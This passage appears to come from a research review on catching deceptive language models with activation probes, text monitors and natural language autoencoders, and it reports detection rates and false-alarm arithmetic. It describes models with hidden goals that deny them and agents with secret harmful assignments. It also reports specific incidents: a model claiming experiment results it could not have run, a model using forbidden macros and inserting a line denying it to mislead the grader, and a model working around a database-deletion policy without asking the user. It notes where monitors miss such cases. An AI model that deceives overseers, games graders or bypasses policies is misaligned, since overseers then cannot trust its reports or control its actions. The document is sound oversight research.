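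Most of the transcripts end with a question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a yes-or-no reply. The earlier answer and the reply may each be honest or deceptive.

| Earlier answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Honest | Lie |
| Deceptive | Lie | Honest |

Neither the word "yes" nor the earlier behaviour alone shows whether the reply is a lie. The design therefore separates labels that coincide in simpler data sets. A probe that responded only to signs of earlier misconduct would be right about half the time on these examples.

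To monitor an agent, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question after each of its actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?". They supply the answer "No", record the probe's score, then do the same with "Yes". The difference between the scores indicates how much the denial looks like a lie. This is more like interviewing the agent than watching a unit during normal operation, although the agent never has to write an answer.

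They tested their most successful probes, which combine six layers and many tokens, on two collections of simulated computer tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which the agent also had a secret harmful assignment. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the text of the agent's actions. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

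The advantage was larger at a 1% false-positive rate. For each of the three largest agents, the best probe caught more harmful steps than the text monitors. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, it caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of them than a monitor running Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

Several conditions favoured the probes. The text monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, which might have revealed its assignment. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each probe's threshold using the harmless steps in the test, so the false-positive rate could be higher in other settings, though they set the text monitors' thresholds the same way. All the harmful agents were following instructions to misbehave. The 1% false-positive rate applies to each step, so a long harmless task has many chances to raise a false alarm. Despite these limits, the result is the strongest evidence that probes can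 compete with text monitors on long tasks.

#### Lies that leave no trace in the text

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that no reader could detect from the transcript. They used eight versions of a Qwen model, each with a hidden goal that it had learned to deny. One version steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs. When it denied having this goal, it was lying, but a version without the goal could give the same denial honestly.

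The best-known probe result for Bird Labs is an AUROC of 0.997, where the probe caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. Of the eight model versions, five had AUROCs above 0.90, two had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.83, and one had an AUROC of 0.63. That last model had learned to do badly at mathematics, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it did not represent itself as having this goal. Its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the behaviour.

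The Bird Labs model behaved normally towards users of the free service. When these users asked about its hidden goal, the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. The model may represent itself differently for each type of customer and not treat the denial as false when talking to a free user. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user could therefore get a reassuring result from the probe and miss the hidden goal.

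A much simpler method did about as well as the probe on these hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying the lie. The median AUROC over the eight versions was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found a similar result with Chinese models that give false answers about politically sensitive events. A censored model could classify its own answers almost as well as an uncensored one could, and linear probes were similarly accurate but required less computation.

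Asking the model may stop working if it learns to deceive its monitors as well as its users, and a probe might then keep some advantage. None of these experiments tested that or compared the probes with SAE latents. They therefore show how well a combination of many activations can detect deception, but not how much worse a smaller set would do.

### From a high AUROC to a flood of alarms

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on their misleading reports. They replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and recorded activations from one of its layers rather than from the models that had written the reports. The probes therefore detected how GLM-4.7-Flash represented the deceptive text, and had no access to anything the original models computed but did not write. A developer could use such a probe on a closed model, but its success is not evidence that deception can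 be detected in the deceiving model's own activations.

The probes were tested on Gemini transcripts. The table shows the share of deceptive transcripts they caught at three thresholds, each set by the false-positive rate on harmless turns.

| What the probe detects | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 2% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three kinds | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

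The test contained only 37 cases of falsification, so the 56.8% recall represents 21 detected cases, and the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 71%. The loosest threshold caught all 37 but could still miss up to 8% of similar cases. The combined test included only two other deceptive transcripts, so it provides almost no evidence about concealment or equivocation.

Recall here is per transcript, while the false-positive rate is per turn. A typical run in the benchmark had 16 turns, so a 2% rate per turn would flag about 28% of harmless runs if errors on different turns were independent. The following example uses the more generous assumption that both rates apply to whole runs.

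Suppose 100 of a million runs contain a falsification.

| False-positive rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 9,999 | 0.19% |
| 2% | 57 | 19,998 | 0.28% |
| 5% | 100 | 49,995 | 0.20% |

At the 2% setting, about one alarm in 350 is real. A stricter threshold does not help, because it halves the false alarms but loses two-thirds of the real cases. The absence of an alarm is not very informative either, since it lowers the chance that a run contains a falsification only from one in 10,000 to about one in 23,000.

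The result depends heavily on how common lying is. During the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a classifier that flags only clear contradictions between what the model did and what it reported, and it flagged 0.18% of episodes in one group of training tasks. At that rate, a million runs would contain 1,800 cases. The 2% setting would catch about 1,020 of them, and nearly 5% of its alarms would be real.

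#### Adding a second check

As in Anthropic's two-stage filter, a slower and more expensive check can examine only the runs that the probe flags. If the two checks make independent errors, each multiplies the odds that a flagged run is deceptive by its own recall divided by its false-positive rate:

$$\text{odds after both} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{R_1}{F_1} \times \frac{R_2}{F_2}$$

Before any check, the odds that a run in the example is a real case are 1 to 9,999. The probe at its 2% setting multiplies them by 0.568/0.02, or about 28. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. It would multiply the odds by another 90, raising the share of real cases to about 20%. A team would have about 250 runs left to read, 51 of them real cases.

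If the second check costs 1,000 times as much per run as the probe, checking only the flagged runs costs about 2% as much as checking every run. But the second check never examines the 43 falsifications that the probe missed. With a second check available, it can make sense to loosen the probe's threshold. At the 5% setting, the combination catches 90 of the 100 cases, and about 15% of the alarms that remain after the second check are real, but the second check has to run two and a half times as often.

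Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because both checks may err on the same cases, such as an honest report of a confusing failure. If the second check wrongly confirmed 10% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%, only about 2.5% of the remaining alarms would be real at the 2% setting. Developers therefore need to test the second check on the cases the probe flags, not on a random sample of harmless runs.

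### From latents to written descriptions

Anthropic's methods changed during 2026. In April, it monitored SAE latents during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. For the July system card for Claude Opus 5, it examined the model's internals mainly with a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which describes an activation in words. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the same approach.

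The use of the two methods overlapped. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that Anthropic had already used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The activation verbalizer in the earlier account of Mythos Preview is one half of an NLA.

#### How the descriptions arise

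An NLA contains two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the vector as $\hat h$. Training rewards the pair for making the two vectors match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

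$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. An uninformative description would score 0 and a perfect one 1. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions left out 20% to 40% of the variation.

An SAE also compresses and rebuilds an activation, but it has to use a fixed dictionary of latents, whereas an NLA can use any sentence. The NLA's objective does not require the sentences to be true or even readable. To keep them readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbalizer to write summaries of text and then penalise it for drifting too far from that style.

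#### What sentences add

A latent labelled "deception" can fire for a lie, a suspicion or a crime novel, whereas a sentence can specify who is deceiving whom and about what. In one test of an early version of Mythos 5.1, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two strategies. It told the user that the second had won decisively in its runs, although it could not run code. At that point in the reply, the NLA described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". A general deception latent could have shown at most that something about deception was active.

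Sentences also help when nobody has anticipated the relevant concept. In a training run of Mythos Preview, the instructions forbade macros (stored sequences of commands). The model used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it had not. The NLA described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, and it needed no list of latents or labelled examples to do so. An overseer with a fixed list would have needed a latent for misleading a grader.

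Older tools such as SAEs remain useful for checking the NLA's descriptions. In a test of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer before using the calculator. They mentioned deception only at the reported number, not in the steps leading up to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the model noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive. The researchers used SAE latents to trace what had influenced the answer and confirmed that the model had relied on its own earlier calculation.

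#### Invented details

NLAs also confabulate, meaning that their descriptions contain false claims. For an input about historical Korean records, one description included a specific source that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

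These tests cover claims about the input text, which anyone can check. There is no similar record for checking claims about what the model believes or intends. In one session with an early version of Opus 5, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows in a database, and the model used a workaround without asking the user. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as having approved this, although no approval appears in the transcript. Either the model falsely believed that the user had approved, or the NLA's descriptions were wrong. Similar descriptions appeared for Mythos 5.1, but the method could have produced the same error both times.

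One way to test claims about a model's beliefs is to change the situation and see whether the NLA descriptions change as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for awareness of being tested. The descriptions mentioned it more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made a test more realistic. This supports using NLAs to compare groups of transcripts, but not necessarily to judge a single one. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions for test awareness, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, which shows that even a full-sentence description can present a topic as a belief.

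In its work on Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate transcripts that other monitors had already flagged as concerning, not as a first alarm. Most of these transcripts came from early versions of each model. An AI investigator examined them using the NLAs, and people then reviewed the patterns it found. This procedure resembles the second check in the example above, but the two system cards' descriptions of it don't include its recall or false-positive rate.

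Another reason to use NLAs late in the process is that they take much more computation than linear probes. The verbalizer is as large as the model it describes and writes one token at a time, so a 100-token description of a single activation takes about 100 steps of a full-size model, while a linear probe needs one weighted sum. The description may be worth the extra computation for an overseer who has to choose among thousands of flagged runs, if a person or another method checks the important claims.
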